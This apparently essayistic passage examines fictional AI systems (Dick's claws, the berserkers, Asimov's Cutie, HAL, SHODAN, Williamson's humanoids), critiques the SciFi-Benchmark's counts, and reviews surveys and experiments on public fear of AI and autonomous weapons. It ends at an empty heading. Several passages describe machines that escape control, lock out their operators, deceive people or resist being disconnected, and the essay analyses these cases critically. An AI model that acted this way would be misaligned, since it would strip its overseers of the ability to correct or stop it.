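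By then the factories have begun designing new types that look human. One is a wounded soldier on a crutch, and another is a thin little boy called David, who carries a teddy bear and asks to come along. Soldiers take them into a bunker out of pity, and the machines then let in the rest. The new types have lead linings, so the tabs no longer affect them.

The safeguard in Dick's story failed because the Americans never made it part of the claws' task. The claws were built to find and kill living people, and the only exception for American soldiers was in a device worn on the wrist. To a factory improving the claws at their task, this tab was just another obstacle between them and their targets. Near the end of the story, the bunker is already full of Davids when Hendricks reaches it, although the old claws following him still respect the tab and keep their distance.

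The characters also struggle to tell who is human. When Hendricks calls the bunker by radio, voices claiming to be his officers tell him everything is all right and ask him to come down. A soldier named Klaus shoots his companion Rudi as a suspected machine, but the body turns out to be flesh and bone. Klaus is a machine himself, and a young woman named Tasso destroys him. She also saves Hendricks from the Davids. Hendricks, who is badly hurt, trusts her and shows her an escape rocket with one seat. He draws her a map to the Moon Base and gives her the signal that will make the base guide her down.

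At the end of Philip K. Dick's "Second Variety", Hendricks sees several more Tassos walking towards him across the ash. He has already told one of them how to reach the Moon base, a sealed habitat that no claw could have found alone. No person in the story stops the claws. His only comfort is that Tasso's bomb was made to destroy other types of claw, which means the machines have already started making weapons to use against each other.

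Fred Saberhagen's berserkers, which first appeared in 1963, are enormous automatic warships from a war between two civilisations that disappeared long ago. One side built them to wipe out the other, and they then wiped out their makers too. They repair and reproduce themselves, and they are still carrying out the order to destroy all life when they reach human space.

Nobody can correct a berserker because everyone who had the authority to do so is dead. Its behavior can't be reliably predicted either, because its builders made some of its decisions depend on the random decay of atoms to confuse the enemy. People can only fight the machines one at a time or trick them.

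In the first story, "Without a Thought", a berserker with a weapon that stops people thinking makes a lone pilot play a board game by radio to check whether the weapon is working. The pilot simplifies the game and sets out boxes of coloured beads that tell his trained animal which move to make. Because the moves continue, the berserker cannot tell when his mind has gone blank, and it holds off until help arrives. The trick deals with only one ship, and the other berserkers remain under the same order.

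### The robot that ran the station well

In Isaac Asimov's "Reason" (1941), two engineers, Powell and Donovan, work on a space station that collects solar energy and beams it to the planets. If the beam drifts even slightly off its receiver, it will burn populated land. The engineers have just assembled QT-1, or Cutie, a robot with unusual powers of reasoning that is meant to replace human supervisors.

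In Isaac Asimov's "Reason", the robot Cutie won't believe that the engineers Powell and Donovan made it. It considers them soft and weak, since they lose consciousness every night, and can't see how such creatures could build something better than themselves. It concludes that the station's energy converter created it, calls the converter the Master, and believes the stars and planets outside are an illusion. The engineers assemble another robot in front of Cutie to prove that they built it, but Cutie replies that they only put together parts the Master had made.

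The other robots convert to Cutie's religion and stop taking human orders. They keep the engineers, Powell and Donovan, out of the control room just as an approaching electron storm threatens to knock the beam off target. The two men wait for news of a catastrophe. After the storm, they find that Cutie has held the beam steady throughout, better than they could have, believing that it was keeping the dials where the Master wanted them.

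Powell explains Cutie's behavior by the laws built into Asimov's robots, which the Encyclopedia traces to this story. A robot must keep people from harm, and must obey them as long as obeying does no harm. Cutie runs the beam better than the engineers do, so letting them run it would endanger people on Earth, and Cutie has to refuse. On this view, Cutie has followed the laws all along without knowing it. The engineers relax and begin to think about giving other groups of robots the same beliefs.

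The two men arguably lost little that mattered. Cutie was supposed to replace them, and it did the job perfectly. They were humiliated and lost a few nights' sleep, but nobody got hurt.

But Powell and Donovan had fully lost control of Cutie during the storm, even though the result was good. They couldn't correct the robot or switch it off, and they didn't know that they wouldn't need to, because Powell thought of his explanation only afterwards. If Cutie's religion had called for a different reading on the dials, they would have been just as unable to stop it, and a city would have burned.

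The result may also be less secure than Powell thinks. Cutie serves Earth only because keeping the dials steady happens to be what Earth needs. If a receiver broke down and people on Earth wanted the beam off, they could tell Cutie, but it doesn't believe they exist. Powell might answer that the laws would make Cutie find some religious reason to comply, and perhaps they would, but he has seen that happen only once, during a single storm.

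The explanation for the robot's disobedience in Asimov's "Reason" is awkwardly similar to the premise of Williamson's "With Folded Hands". Williamson's humanoids also disobey people to protect them, and are also better than people at most jobs. Asimov's story is a comedy and Williamson's a nightmare largely because Asimov's robot controls only an energy beam, while the humanoids control everything.

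### Which of these machines needs a grudge

SHODAN's attack in *System Shock* requires ambitions of her own and a low opinion of everybody else, as the revolt in *R.U.R.* requires robots who despise their masters. If she felt nothing about people, the hacker's alteration might have produced an AI that helped Diego steal his virus and otherwise kept the station running. An author who uses hostility as the cause has to explain where it came from. The explanation in *System Shock*, that SHODAN reconsiders her position and decides she is a god, is rather vague.

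The humanoids, the claws and the berserkers escape control without any such feeling. Sledge did not specify how the humanoids should weigh safety against freedom, the claws' designers did not specify which side the claws were on, and the berserkers' builders did not specify when to stop. In each case the machines follow their orders, and the disaster comes from what the orders omit. Dick's characters argue about whether the claws are a new species or only "machines with a job", and the plot works either way.

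HAL falls somewhere in between. Its contradictory orders are enough to explain the false alarm about the antenna, but they explain the murders only if HAL also minds being disconnected. HAL then has something of its own to protect, though it acts without hatred and is courteous to Bowman almost to the end. If HAL had been indifferent to disconnection, the two astronauts might have shut it down and flown on without learning what caused the fault.

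The suits in "Oxygen" have no feelings and carry out the company's order as intended, so the story fits neither group. Wording the order more carefully would only make the suits more efficient. The same is true of Diego's part in *System Shock* until SHODAN stops working for him.

A machine's opinion of people is also a poor predictor of how much harm it does. Cutie thinks Powell and Donovan are inferior creatures who have outlived their usefulness, but it makes sure they have food, clothing and shelter. The humanoids cut into Sledge's brain even though they are devoted to him.

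## What counts across hundreds of works show

Most of the stories discussed so far have machines that go wrong, so they can't show how often that happens in fiction. A few researchers have classified machines as hostile or helpful across much larger numbers of works. In their film counts, both kinds are common and appear about equally often.

### Friends and villains on film

According to Stat Significant's *How Often is AI Depicted in Movies*, which draws on a collection of plot summaries, AI is a villain in roughly half of its film appearances, and this share has hardly changed in seventy years. Some films have AI as both hero and villain, such as *Terminator 2*, in which two machines fight each other.

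The steadiness is a little surprising, because *The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction* describes a fear of robots that eased after the 1950s and returned in the 1980s. Both accounts may be right. The encyclopedia mostly describes written stories and well-remembered films, while a count gives *The Terminator* the same weight as an obscure film. There were also probably too few AI films in the 1950s for a change in their share to mean much.

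Oliveira and Yadollahi studied a narrower group, 34 popular films and franchises with social robots, meaning robots that interact with people. They recorded common plot devices, the robots' abilities and their relationships with humans. The robots tended to be either extremely sociable or violent and destructive, and the sociable ones were slightly more common. Their relationships with people were mostly friendships or feuds. The focus on social robots probably raised the share of friendly ones, since a computer with no body, like HAL, might not qualify.

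The largest of the film studies, *The Fictional Archetypes of AI* (Peiro, Loup and Aroles, 2025), sorts machines by their role. Peiro, Loup and Aroles searched the Internet Movie Database for keywords related to robots and artificial intelligence and found 113 films. They ran 565 pages of synopses through Alceste, a program that groups passages by the words that tend to occur together, and labeled the six resulting classes support, antagonist, relationship, production, rule and institution.

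Peiro and colleagues use these classes to derive four ways of representing AI: a single machine or a whole system, working either for humanity or against it. Two of the four types are hostile, but the types need not be equally common, so the share of hostile films could be more or less than half. Some machines would also be hard to classify. SHODAN is a single character who runs an entire station, and Williamson's humanoids are a system that believes it works for humanity, though nearly everyone else would say it works against it.

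### A count made from memory

By far the largest count is a by-product of *SciFi-Benchmark* (Sermanet, Majumdar and Sindhwani, 2025), a safety test of what a robot controlled by a modern language model would do in the situations that fictional machines face. The researchers asked a language model to list works in which a robot or AI behaves well or badly. After several rounds they had 824 entries: 215 films, 313 television series and episodes, 201 works of written fiction and 95 non-fiction books.

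The model then listed the moments in each work when a machine makes a decision. It turned them into questions, each with several possible answers, usually including what the machine did in the story. This gave 9,056 questions and 53,384 answers.

The model relied on its training, without being given the books or scripts, and Sermanet and colleagues acknowledge that it sometimes got the stories wrong. Their example is Skynet, the military network in *The Terminator*, which starts a nuclear war because it sees humans as a threat to itself. In the model's version, Skynet decides it must destroy humanity to protect the planet. They argue that such errors don't matter much for their purpose, since an invented dilemma can test a robot as well as a real one. That is reasonable, but the errors matter a good deal to anyone who wants to know what is in the stories.

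Other mistakes are easy to find. In one question based on *R.U.R.*, a robot watches molten metal become parts for new robots in the stamping mill, but Čapek's robots are made of flesh, and the stamping mill is where the factory destroys faulty ones. In a question based on Asimov's "Runaround", the model swaps the law about obedience with the law about self-preservation, although the plot depends on the conflict between them.

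The model also described machines and events that aren't in the works. *The Girl with All the Gifts* is a zombie film with no AI in it, but the model described a "Smart Hub" that tricks the characters by tampering with gates. It also described a group of small repair robots in *Star Trek: The Next Generation* trying to deactivate the android Data. In the episode, Data defends the robots, and they don't attack him. Both invented incidents went into the analysis of why and how fictional machines behave badly.

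### Why the machines make bad decisions

For that analysis, a language model tagged 13,058 moments from 783 of the works, about seventeen per work. The seven most frequent reasons are below, each with an example from Sermanet and colleagues.

| Reason for the decision | Frequency | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Misinterpretation of directives | 14.8% | Radius leads the revolt in *R.U.R.* |
| Utilitarian calculation | 14.6% | Street Sweepers use force on humans in *Earth: Final Conflict* |
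| Conflicting goals | 11.9% | K.I.F.T. kills a man it could have disabled in *Knight Rider 2000* |
| Questionable risk assessment | 11.3% | A building's control system traps an FBI agent in *The X-Files* |
| Wrong conclusion | 5.9% | Cutie decides that it has a divine Master in "Reason" |
| Self-preservation | 5.1% | A swarm treats people as biomass in Michael Crichton's *Prey* |
| Lack of common sense | 3.7% | A computer gives out any information to anyone in "A Logic Named Joe" |

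These percentages are based on moments within stories, not on whole stories. One story can supply many moments, and one moment can have several reasons. When the autopilot in *WALL-E* hides a living plant from the ship's captain, the model tagged the moment with a misinterpreted directive, conflicting goals and a wrong conclusion. The figures are described as frequencies in the 13,058 moments, so 14.8% could be a share of the moments or of all the tags. Either way, it does not mean that about one story in seven is about a misinterpreted directive.

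The frequencies drop from 3.7% for the seventh reason to 0.5% for the eighth. This suggests that the model started with a short list of suggested reasons and only occasionally added its own. If so, the ranking depends partly on what was on that list. The tags after the seventh include both "Mission Prioritization" and "Mission Priority", so nobody seems to have merged the duplicates.

The most frequent reason is also very broad. Radius leads the robots against their makers because he despises people and wants to be rid of them. He isn't misinterpreting an order, and even by the model's own explanation he had no direct instruction. The autopilot in *WALL-E* exactly obeys a standing order never to return to Earth. Like the berserkers, it is still following an order long after the reason for it has gone.

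The table gives weak support to the idea that most fictional machines escape control without any ill will. Self-preservation accounts for only 5.1%, and a separate tag for self-interest for 0.3%, but if Radius counts as a case of misinterpretation, other resentful machines may too. The close readings in the last section also support the idea.

A second set of tags describes how the machines misbehave. The most frequent are "Lacks Empathy" at 18.4% and "Deceptive" at 12.0%, while "Aggressive" and "Violent" are at 1.3% and 1.2%. These figures don't show how many of the machines attack people, because the tags overlap and an attack may be counted under a different one. In *The Mitchells vs. the Machines*, robots capture people to turn them into robots, and the printed example lists this under "Lacks Empathy".

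### Where the 21.2% comes from

The most quotable result in *SciFi-Benchmark* is that fictional machines' decisions match human values only 21.2% of the time. This figure comes from just six of the paper's 824 works: *2001: A Space Odyssey*, *R.U.R.*, "Runaround", *The Terminator*, *WALL-E* and *Superintelligence*. The abstract gives it soon after mentioning the 824 works, so a reader could easily think it covers all of them.

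Three people judged the possible answers to 51 questions from these works as desirable, undesirable or neutral. The main results use the 189 answers, out of 264, on which all three agreed. The 21.2% figure covers only the answers that describe what the machine did in the story. Each question has at most one such answer, so 21.2% works out at seven decisions out of 33.

Thirty-three decisions is a very small sample. Even if they had been picked at random from all of science fiction, the true share could easily be anywhere between about 11% and 38%. The choice of works was also far from random. Two of the six feature some of the most famous murderous machines in film. *Superintelligence* is a nonfiction book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, and its machines come from thought experiments about how AI could go wrong, such as one in which a machine told to make people smile paralyses their faces.

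A machine can also fail this test without hurting anyone. In the questions from *R.U.R.*, all three judges thought it undesirable for a robot to shut itself down in protest at how people treat robots, but acceptable for it to submit quietly while scientists dissect it. In the play's most hopeful moment, in the last act, a robot offers to be dissected in place of the robot he loves. The judges couldn't agree on this answer, so it isn't in the main results.

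Whether a robot's act counts as misbehaviour can depend on who is judging, as *WALL-E* shows. The robot's job is to crush trash, but when he finds a green shoot growing in an old boot, he keeps it safe. All three judges approved, but the language model that tagged misbehaviour listed his departure from the trash-crushing directive as disobedience caused by curiosity and a lack of understanding.

Sermanet and colleagues contrast the 21.2% with 79.4% for Gemini 1.5 Pro, the language model they tested, and 95.8% for the same model with the best set of written rules. The comparison is uneven because the language model had to judge whether each possible answer was good or bad, and guessing would have scored about 52%. The fictional machines were scored on what their writers had them do, such as starting a nuclear war in *The Terminator*.

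### How the choice of works adds villains

A list made from memory over-represents hostile machines, because they are easier to remember. Suppose 1,000 stories include a robot, and the robot attacks somebody in 200 of them. If people remember half of the attacking robots but only a tenth of the others, their list will have 100 attackers and 80 others. Even if they count correctly, attackers will make up 56% of their list, compared with 20% of the robots in the stories.

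Selecting works in which a machine makes an important decision has a similar effect. A robot that serves dinner in the background of a novel makes no such decision, so it is left off the list. When a decision drives a plot, it is often a bad one, since a sensible choice can end the story early. Sermanet and colleagues also point out that writers need to produce something people will pay for, and this may draw attention away from the duller problems that real robots could cause.

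The film studies have a milder form of the same problem. A keyword search finds only films whose descriptions mention a robot, and it misses some of those. Peiro and colleagues treat their 113 films as all the films about AI, but the list in *SciFi-Benchmark* has 215 film entries. Some of these are duplicates or have no AI, though surely not half. Synopses also leave out machines that do their jobs without causing trouble.

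Counting decisions rather than works gives extra weight to villains that act often. In the tagged list for *WALL-E*, the autopilot makes seven of the sixteen decisions, and its concealment of the plant is listed twice. A robot that helps someone once and then leaves the story would appear at most once.

Some of the entries in *SciFi-Benchmark*'s list have little to do with villainous machines. Sixteen are for Neil Gaiman's fantasy comic *The Sandman*, and others are for *A Wizard of Earthsea* and *Bob's Burgers*, a cartoon about a family restaurant. *Doctor Who* and its companion documentary series have 35 entries between them, but there is no separate entry for "Oxygen", the episode with murderous spacesuits. "With Folded Hands" and the berserker stories are missing. It is hard to say whether the list has too many hostile machines or too few, and anyone who wanted to correct for the bias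 would have to start again with a better list.

The plot summaries probably give the most useful figure for the share of hostile machines, roughly half, but even that is likely too high for fiction as a whole. It also includes every kind of villain, from a computer that lies to a robot army.

### Space stations, swarms and walkers

None of these studies appears to have counted how many of the machines are on space stations, how many attack as swarms or how many are walkers. *SciFi-Benchmark* tags why and how a machine misbehaves, but not where it does so or what it looks like. The swarm in *Prey* is in the data, but only as an example of self-preservation. Peiro and colleagues sort machines into six classes by role. These studies therefore give no figure for how typical a robot attack on a sealed habitat is, either among station stories or among stories about hostile machines.

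Gary Westfahl's bibliography of space-station stories would be a better place to start than the 824 entries, because he chose stories that had a station in them, regardless of what the machines on board did. Adding the setting to the 824 entries would mostly mean sorting what a language model recalled from its training data.

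## What surveys show about fiction and fear of AI

Researchers have to ask people whether fiction's hostile machines frighten them, because counting the machines would not show this. The most useful early survey is a British one from 2019, a few years before chatbots gave most people direct experience of AI. Respondents first described AI in their own words, then answered questions about the uprising narrative and seven other ideas.

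### Four hopes, each with its own fear

In *Scary Robots*, Cave, Coughlan and Dihal surveyed 1,078 people and weighted the answers to match the UK population. Cave and Dihal had already argued that English-language stories about intelligent machines express four hopes, and that each hope can turn into a particular fear.

People hope AI will keep them alive indefinitely (immortality), but fear becoming more machine than human (inhumanity). They hope it will free them from work (ease), but fear that nobody will need them (obsolescence). They hope for company that satisfies every desire (gratification), but fear that people will lose interest in each other (alienation). They also hope AI will protect them by giving them power over others (dominance), but fear that it will turn on them (uprising). With Williamson's humanoids, ease leads to obsolescence, and with Dick's claws, dominance leads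 to uprising.

People in the survey saw the eight ideas one at a time, in random order, without labels showing which were hopes. They said whether they had heard of each one in the media or in conversation. They then gave it two scores from 1 to 10, the first from concerned to excited and the second from unlikely to likely. The percentages below count only scores of 1 to 3 and 8 to 10, so they leave out people who answered 4 to 7.

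| Idea | What AI might do | Had heard of it | Concerned | Excited | Likely | Unlikely |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immortality | Improve medicine until we live forever | 19% | 21% | 25% | 19% | 28% |
| Inhumanity | Turn our bodies mostly into machines | 13% | 38% | 8% | 12% | 30% |
| Ease | Do more everyday tasks for us | 53% | 13% | 29% | 48% | 5% |
| Obsolescence | Replace people in work and social life | 55% | 51% | 8% | 35% | 12% |
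| Gratification | Become a perfect friend | 16% | 30% | 11% | 18% | 26% |
| Alienation | Please us so well that we prefer it to people | 20% | 51% | 8% | 18% | 25% |
| Dominance | Give our military smarter weapons | 30% | 34% | 17% | 42% | 7% |
| Uprising | Let computers become more powerful than us | 44% | 45% | 7% | 30% | 16% |

The idea of an AI uprising was well known and worried many people, though obsolescence and alienation worried slightly more people. Only 30% thought an uprising was likely and 16% thought it unlikely, which leaves more than half without a firm view. Cave and colleagues write that most people thought it likely, but their own figures don't support that.

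The statement people judged was also much milder than its label: AI might enable computers to become "more powerful than us". It didn't mention an attack, and nobody in the survey gave an opinion on whether the machines would then turn on people. Someone who expected machines like Asimov's Cutie, which takes over the station but hurts no one, could have called the statement likely. Some of the 45% who were concerned must have imagined something more like the Terminator, but we can't tell from the figures how many.

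Men were more likely than women to have heard of the idea (48% against 39%). Cave and colleagues suggest this may be because science fiction has mostly been aimed at adolescent boys. Better-off and better-educated people were also more likely to know it (47% against 39%). This surprised the researchers, because British tabloids often illustrate even harmless news about AI with a picture of the Terminator.

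### Many robots, hardly any films

Before they saw any of these statements, 622 people said how they would describe artificial intelligence to a friend. Of these, 156 (25%) mentioned robots. Only 14 (about 2%) mentioned fiction, and two named *The Terminator*.

Fourteen people referred to a story, so at least 142 of the 156 who thought of robots did so without mentioning one. Thirty-six people gave only a short, fearful reply such as "scary" or "creepy", more than twice as many as mentioned any film or series.

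People named *A.I. Artificial Intelligence* most often, six times. It is about a largely harmless robot boy who wants his adoptive mother to love him. People may have named it more often than *The Terminator* because its title is the phrase used in the question. *Star Trek* got two mentions, and *I, Robot* and *Star Wars* got one each.

This counts against the view that the public sees AI mainly through killer-robot films, but doesn't refute it. The question was what AI is, and people rarely explain where they got an idea unless asked. Someone who writes "robots" may be picturing a metal skeleton with red eyes or a car factory.

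People cite fiction much more often when asked where they learn about AI. For *Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic* (2021), Kelley, Yang and colleagues surveyed 10,005 people in eight countries in July 2019. Films or television shows were a source for 40%, compared with 45% for social media, 42% for television reports and 13% for personal experience with AI products. One American was amazed that anyone could be hopeful after watching science fiction, since "It ALWAYS ends badly".

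People can learn about AI from films without the films making them afraid of it. When Kelley and colleagues asked what feelings AI brought to mind, they put replies that named Skynet or the Terminator in a group called "futuristic", which they considered neither positive nor negative. They put replies about AI taking over in a separate group, "worrying". Replies that did both counted in both groups, but the researchers don't report how many there were.

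### What people fear now

Those answers are from 2019, and people can now base their views on much more than films. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from late September, 73% of Americans said, when asked directly, that they were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, and 38% were very concerned. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, from the same month, found that most Americans also worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people.

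People can worry about many things at once, however, and takeover ranks lower when they have to choose between worries. Quinnipiac University Poll also asked Americans which concerned them more, humans using AI to harm humanity or autonomous AI agents doing so. 52% chose humans and 33% chose AI agents. In System Shock, Edward Diego represents the first danger and SHODAN the second. A third is still a large share of people to be more concerned about the AI itself.

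When YouGov asked Americans in February and March 2026 about the effects of technology, 84% were concerned about misinformation and 83% about privacy, but only 41% were concerned that a technology would end the human race. The question covered every technology, including nuclear weapons, so concern should have been at least as high as for AI alone, but it was much lower than Quinnipiac's 73%. The difference probably has to do with the wording, since it takes less worry to agree that AI could potentially threaten human survival than to agree that something will end it. The polls were also about seven months apart, and Quinnipiac's came just after public warnings about rogue AI agents.

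In an October poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, about eight in ten Americans said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026), which reports the poll, describes the risk of AI escaping human control as "once the stuff of science fiction". But people may want human control for more ordinary reasons, such as having a person to complain to when a computer turns down their loan.

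Some surveys leave out AI takeover. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) covers the effects that Americans expect AI to have in thirteen areas over the next ten years. Sixty-nine percent expected a bad effect on privacy, 61% on children's safety online, 58% on jobs and 51% on the accuracy of news. These figures show that people have many other reasons to dislike AI, but they can't show that people care less about human survival or control over AI, which were not among the thirteen areas.

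The best way to learn why people distrust AI is to let them give their own reasons, as Civiqs' *Public Perceptions of AI* (2025) does. Civiqs polled more than 10,000 Americans between April and August 2025, and two-thirds did not trust AI to be safe. Their main reasons were that AI gives inaccurate information, that bad actors can misuse it, and that there is too little control and regulation. The last reason could include a fear of losing control of the machines, but a robot revolt was not among the main reasons.

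AI researchers gave similar answers in a slightly older survey. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports responses from more than 4,000 of them in the summer of 2024. When asked for the one thing that worried them most, only 3% named a risk to human existence, and another 4% named keeping AI under control or in line with human values. More named malicious use (11%), misuse (10%), misinformation (9%) and jobs (7%). One researcher mentioned HAL and Skynet only to say that theLESS intelligent AI people use for their own benefit was the real worry, so a count of film references would have misclassified this answer as fear of machines like those in the films.

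People therefore seem to worry less about an AI takeover than about misinformation, privacy and misuse, and about as much as they worry about jobs, or a little less. But nearly all of these figures are American, and no single poll compared all five concerns.

Fiction does not easily explain recent changes in how much people worry about AI. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the share of American liberals worried about this rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in 2026, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%. Both groups had access to the same films. Gallup (2026) found that the share of Americans who thought AI did more harm than good was 40% in 2023, 31% in 2025 and 39% in 2026. *The Terminator* was equally available in all three years, so news, politics or people's own use of AI is a more likely cause of these changes.

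### People who watch science fiction like technology more

None of these polls compares people who watch a lot of science fiction with people who watch little. Studies that do have mostly found that heavier viewers are keener on new technology. Brewer and colleagues (2022) found this for AI in *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes toward Artificial Intelligence*, and other studies have found it for therapeutic cloning, gene editing and robotic space probes. Weapons may be an exception, since Young and Carpenter (2018) found that people who had seen more films about frightening armed machines were more opposed to autonomous weapons.

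In a February 2024 survey of 1,015 American adults, people who watched more science fiction were more supportive of two technologies that don't exist: uploading human minds to computers and making other planets fit to live on. Total television and film viewing had no clear link to support, so the link seems to be with science fiction in particular. People who closely followed science news were also more supportive of both technologies, and for making planets fit to live on, this link was stronger than the one with science fiction.

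Science fiction often makes AI the villain, yet its viewers are friendly towards AI, possibly because even a frightening film shows the technology working. In *2001: A Space Odyssey*, HAL plays chess, recognises faces and holds a conversation before it murders most of the crew, and a viewer in 1968 might well have wanted a computer that could do those things.

The other explanation is that people who already like technology choose to watch science fiction, and the films don't change their opinion of AI. In a hypothetical town of 1,000 people, half are technology enthusiasts. Among the enthusiasts, 60% watch science fiction every week and 60% support AI. Among everyone else, 20% watch every week and 20% support AI. Within each group, viewers and non-viewers are equally likely to support AI. Of the town's 400 weekly viewers, 200 (50%) support AI, compared with 200 (33%) of the 600 other people.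 Viewers are 17 points more supportive even though the films changed nobody's mind.

Researchers try to deal with this by comparing people of the same age, sex, education and so on. This helps, because in the 2024 survey men and younger people were more supportive of both technologies. But it only accounts for differences that researchers have measured, and few surveys measure lifelong enthusiasm for gadgets.

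The films could still be frightening people despite this correlation. If enthusiasts start out very keen on AI and *The Terminator* makes them slightly less keen, they may still be keener than people who would never watch it. The survey would then show viewers as less afraid than everyone else, even though the film had made them more afraid than they were before.

A question about how often someone watches science fiction doesn't distinguish *WALL-E* from *The Terminator*, although one might reassure people and the other alarm them. It is also hard to compare people who have seen films about AI with people who haven't. Kelley and colleagues cite a 2016 CBS News survey in which only 19% of people had seen none of several well-known AI films, and those people are probably unusual in other ways too.

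Surveying the same people more than once would help show whether watching robot films came before worrying about AI. If people who watched more of these films in the spring had become more worried by the summer than similar people who had not, that would be better evidence than any single survey can give. The Annenberg Public Policy Center interviewed 1,241 people twice in 2026, about four months apart. It asked how much they had heard about AI and how often they used it, but not what they had been watching.

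### Do friendly robots make friendly attitudes?

Another way to look for an effect of fiction is to compare countries that tell different stories. The usual example is Japan. People often say the Japanese are relaxed about robots because they grew up with friendly fictional ones, such as Osamu Tezuka's Astro Boy. This explanation is right only if robots are friendlier in Japanese stories than in Western ones, Japanese people feel more positive about AI than Western people do, and the stories are at least part of the reason.

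Cave and colleagues cite a Royal Society report that people in Japan and South Korea are much more positive about seeing AI as a friend. In their own British survey, the idea of a perfect AI friend concerned 30% of people and excited only 11%. But someone could want a robot companion and still expect machines to take over.

The eight-country survey by Kelley and colleagues left out Japan but included South Korea. When asked how AI made them feel, 14% of South Koreans gave a worried reply, compared with 30% of Americans. But South Koreans didn't seem to be looking forward to robot friends. Only 6% gave an excited reply, the lowest share of the eight countries, and 61% expected AI to weaken personal relationships, the highest share.

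Kelley and colleagues connect the South Korean answers with experience. The country had more robots for its size than any other, and people there often talked about AI assistants and home automation. If familiarity with real machines explains the low level of worry, there is less reason to credit fiction, and the same could be true of Japan. Respondents in India and Nigeria were even less worried, at 9% and 11%, and neither country is famous for stories about friendly robots. However, those samples were young and mostly male, and survey panels in India are known for giving answers they think will please.

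The stories are more mixed than the claim suggests. Hoshino's manga of *The Two Faces of Tomorrow* is about a war with a machine, and people can like the piloted giant robots of Japanese animation without trusting a machine to act by itself.

There is very little evidence on whether the stories cause the attitudes. Biały, Elliot and Meckin (2025), in *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors*, reviewed 251 publications on public attitudes to AI and concluded that cultural narratives help shape them. Fifteen of the publications, about 6%, covered Japan. A proper test would compare Japanese people who grew up with stories about friendly robots with Japanese people who did not, but it might be hard to find enough people who did not.

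## What experiments and the "killer robots" campaign show

Experiments can avoid the problem that left the surveys inconclusive, because researchers randomly assign what each participant sees. Some of the early ones were about autonomous weapons, after campaigners had named these weapons "killer robots", a term that evokes films.

### A campaign that both sides linked to the movies

The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental organisations, began in April 2013 and wants a ban on fully autonomous weapons. Its members use the term "killer robots" to interest the public in a complicated subject, and news editors have often illustrated the story with pictures of the Terminator. People who want to develop the weapons accuse the campaigners of using pop culture to scare people. Charli Carpenter and Kevin Young, political scientists at the University of Massachusetts Amherst,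 wrote on the politics site Good Authority that both sides assumed they knew how Americans react to such references, but hardly anyone had tested this.

Carpenter interviewed leading campaigners and attended their events for *Rethinking the Political / -Science- / Fiction Nexus* (2016). Campaigners, not just journalists, made film references. Mary Wareham, who coordinated the campaign, published "Robocop Hits the Right Messages" in February 2014 and "Science Fiction May Become Reality with Killer Robots" three months later, and Carpenter cites both. Interviews like these can show what campaigners hoped the references would do, but not whether the public responded.

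### Most Americans were opposed under either name

Carpenter had already put that question to the public in May 2013, a few weeks after the launch, through a YouGov survey of 1,000 American adults. According to *Survey shows widespread public opposition to 'killer robots'* (2013), 55% opposed autonomous weapons, including 39% strongly opposed. Nearly 20% were unsure, which leaves about a quarter in favour.

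The poll included a small framing experiment. Some randomly chosen respondents read about "killer robots" and the rest about "fully autonomous weapons", and the two groups gave much the same answers. Carpenter also varied the campaign's name when she asked whether people supported it, and that made no difference either. She concluded that the weapons themselves scare people and the label adds nothing, so campaigners were "channeling popular concern" that already existed.

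People's own explanations fit this fairly well. Opponents worried that the weapons would malfunction, have no conscience, fail to tell civilians from soldiers, or escape human control, or that dictators would use them against their own people. The claws in Dick's "Second Variety" have most of these faults, but people can worry that a machine will shoot the wrong person without having read the story. Supporters of the weapons mostly wanted to protect the troops.

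*How Do Americans Feel About Fully Autonomous Weapons* (Carpenter, 2013) reports that opposition is highest among people on active duty, and the university's figure for them is 73%. This would count against the idea that opposition comes from civilians influenced by films. But well under 1% of American adults are on active duty, so a random sample of 1,000 would include only about half a dozen of them, and a percentage based on so few people means very little. The figures for veterans (63%) and military families (62%) are also above the average and probably rest on more people.

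Later that summer Carpenter (2013), in *Beyond Robopocalypticism*, doubted that killer-robot films were the main source of public concern. Film and television show many kinds of armed robot, including decent ones, so she thought it more interesting to ask why the uprising story had become so prominent in politics. She guessed that people were already uneasy about machines that kill and picked the story that matched their unease. If she is right, the fear explains the story's popularity, and the campaign's opponents reversed cause and effect.

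Opposition to autonomous weapons extends beyond the United States. In an Ipsos poll in 26 countries, 61% opposed them and 22% supported them (Human Rights Watch, 2019). The campaign, which Human Rights Watch coordinated, paid for the poll, but the result is close to Carpenter's.

### How far the question decides the answer

In *Public opinion and the politics of the killer robots debate* (2016), Michael Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, tested how firm this opposition was. He asked a new group of Americans a version of Carpenter's question and gave some of them more context. He told some that the weapons would be more effective than the alternatives, and others that they would not. He also mentioned protecting American troops. Without context, 48% were opposed and 38% in favour, and support rose when the weapons seemed more necessary.

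Part of the debate that followed was about the Martens Clause, a provision in the laws of war that appeals to the "dictates of public conscience" where no specific rule exists. Campaigners rely on the clause, but Horowitz thought public opinion changed too easily for anyone to claim yet that autonomous weapons violate the public conscience.

Carpenter objected that leading questions can produce almost any answer. Horowitz had asked people to imagine the weapons working well, but not killing civilians or going out of control. She also said that conscience concerns what people think is right, and that in his scenarios he had asked them only what would be useful.

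Horowitz replied that he had left out the bad scenarios because Carpenter had already shown that people opposed autonomous weapons, and he wanted to see whether they would still object when given favorable ones. If they had, that would have been especially strong evidence for her side. He also pointed out a weakness in her method. Someone who dislikes all weapons will say that they oppose autonomous ones, and in a poll this will look like an objection to autonomy.

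Carpenter and Horowitz were mostly measuring different things, and each was right about what they measured. Carpenter's poll is a better guide to what people think when nobody has prompted them, and Horowitz's experiment to what might happen once a government starts making its case.

Carpenter found that opinion was the same whether a weapon had a lurid name or a dull one, while Horowitz found that opinion changed with what the weapon could do. People seem to respond to what they expect a weapon to do, so a film would have to change that expectation to have much influence.

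### Asking about the films first

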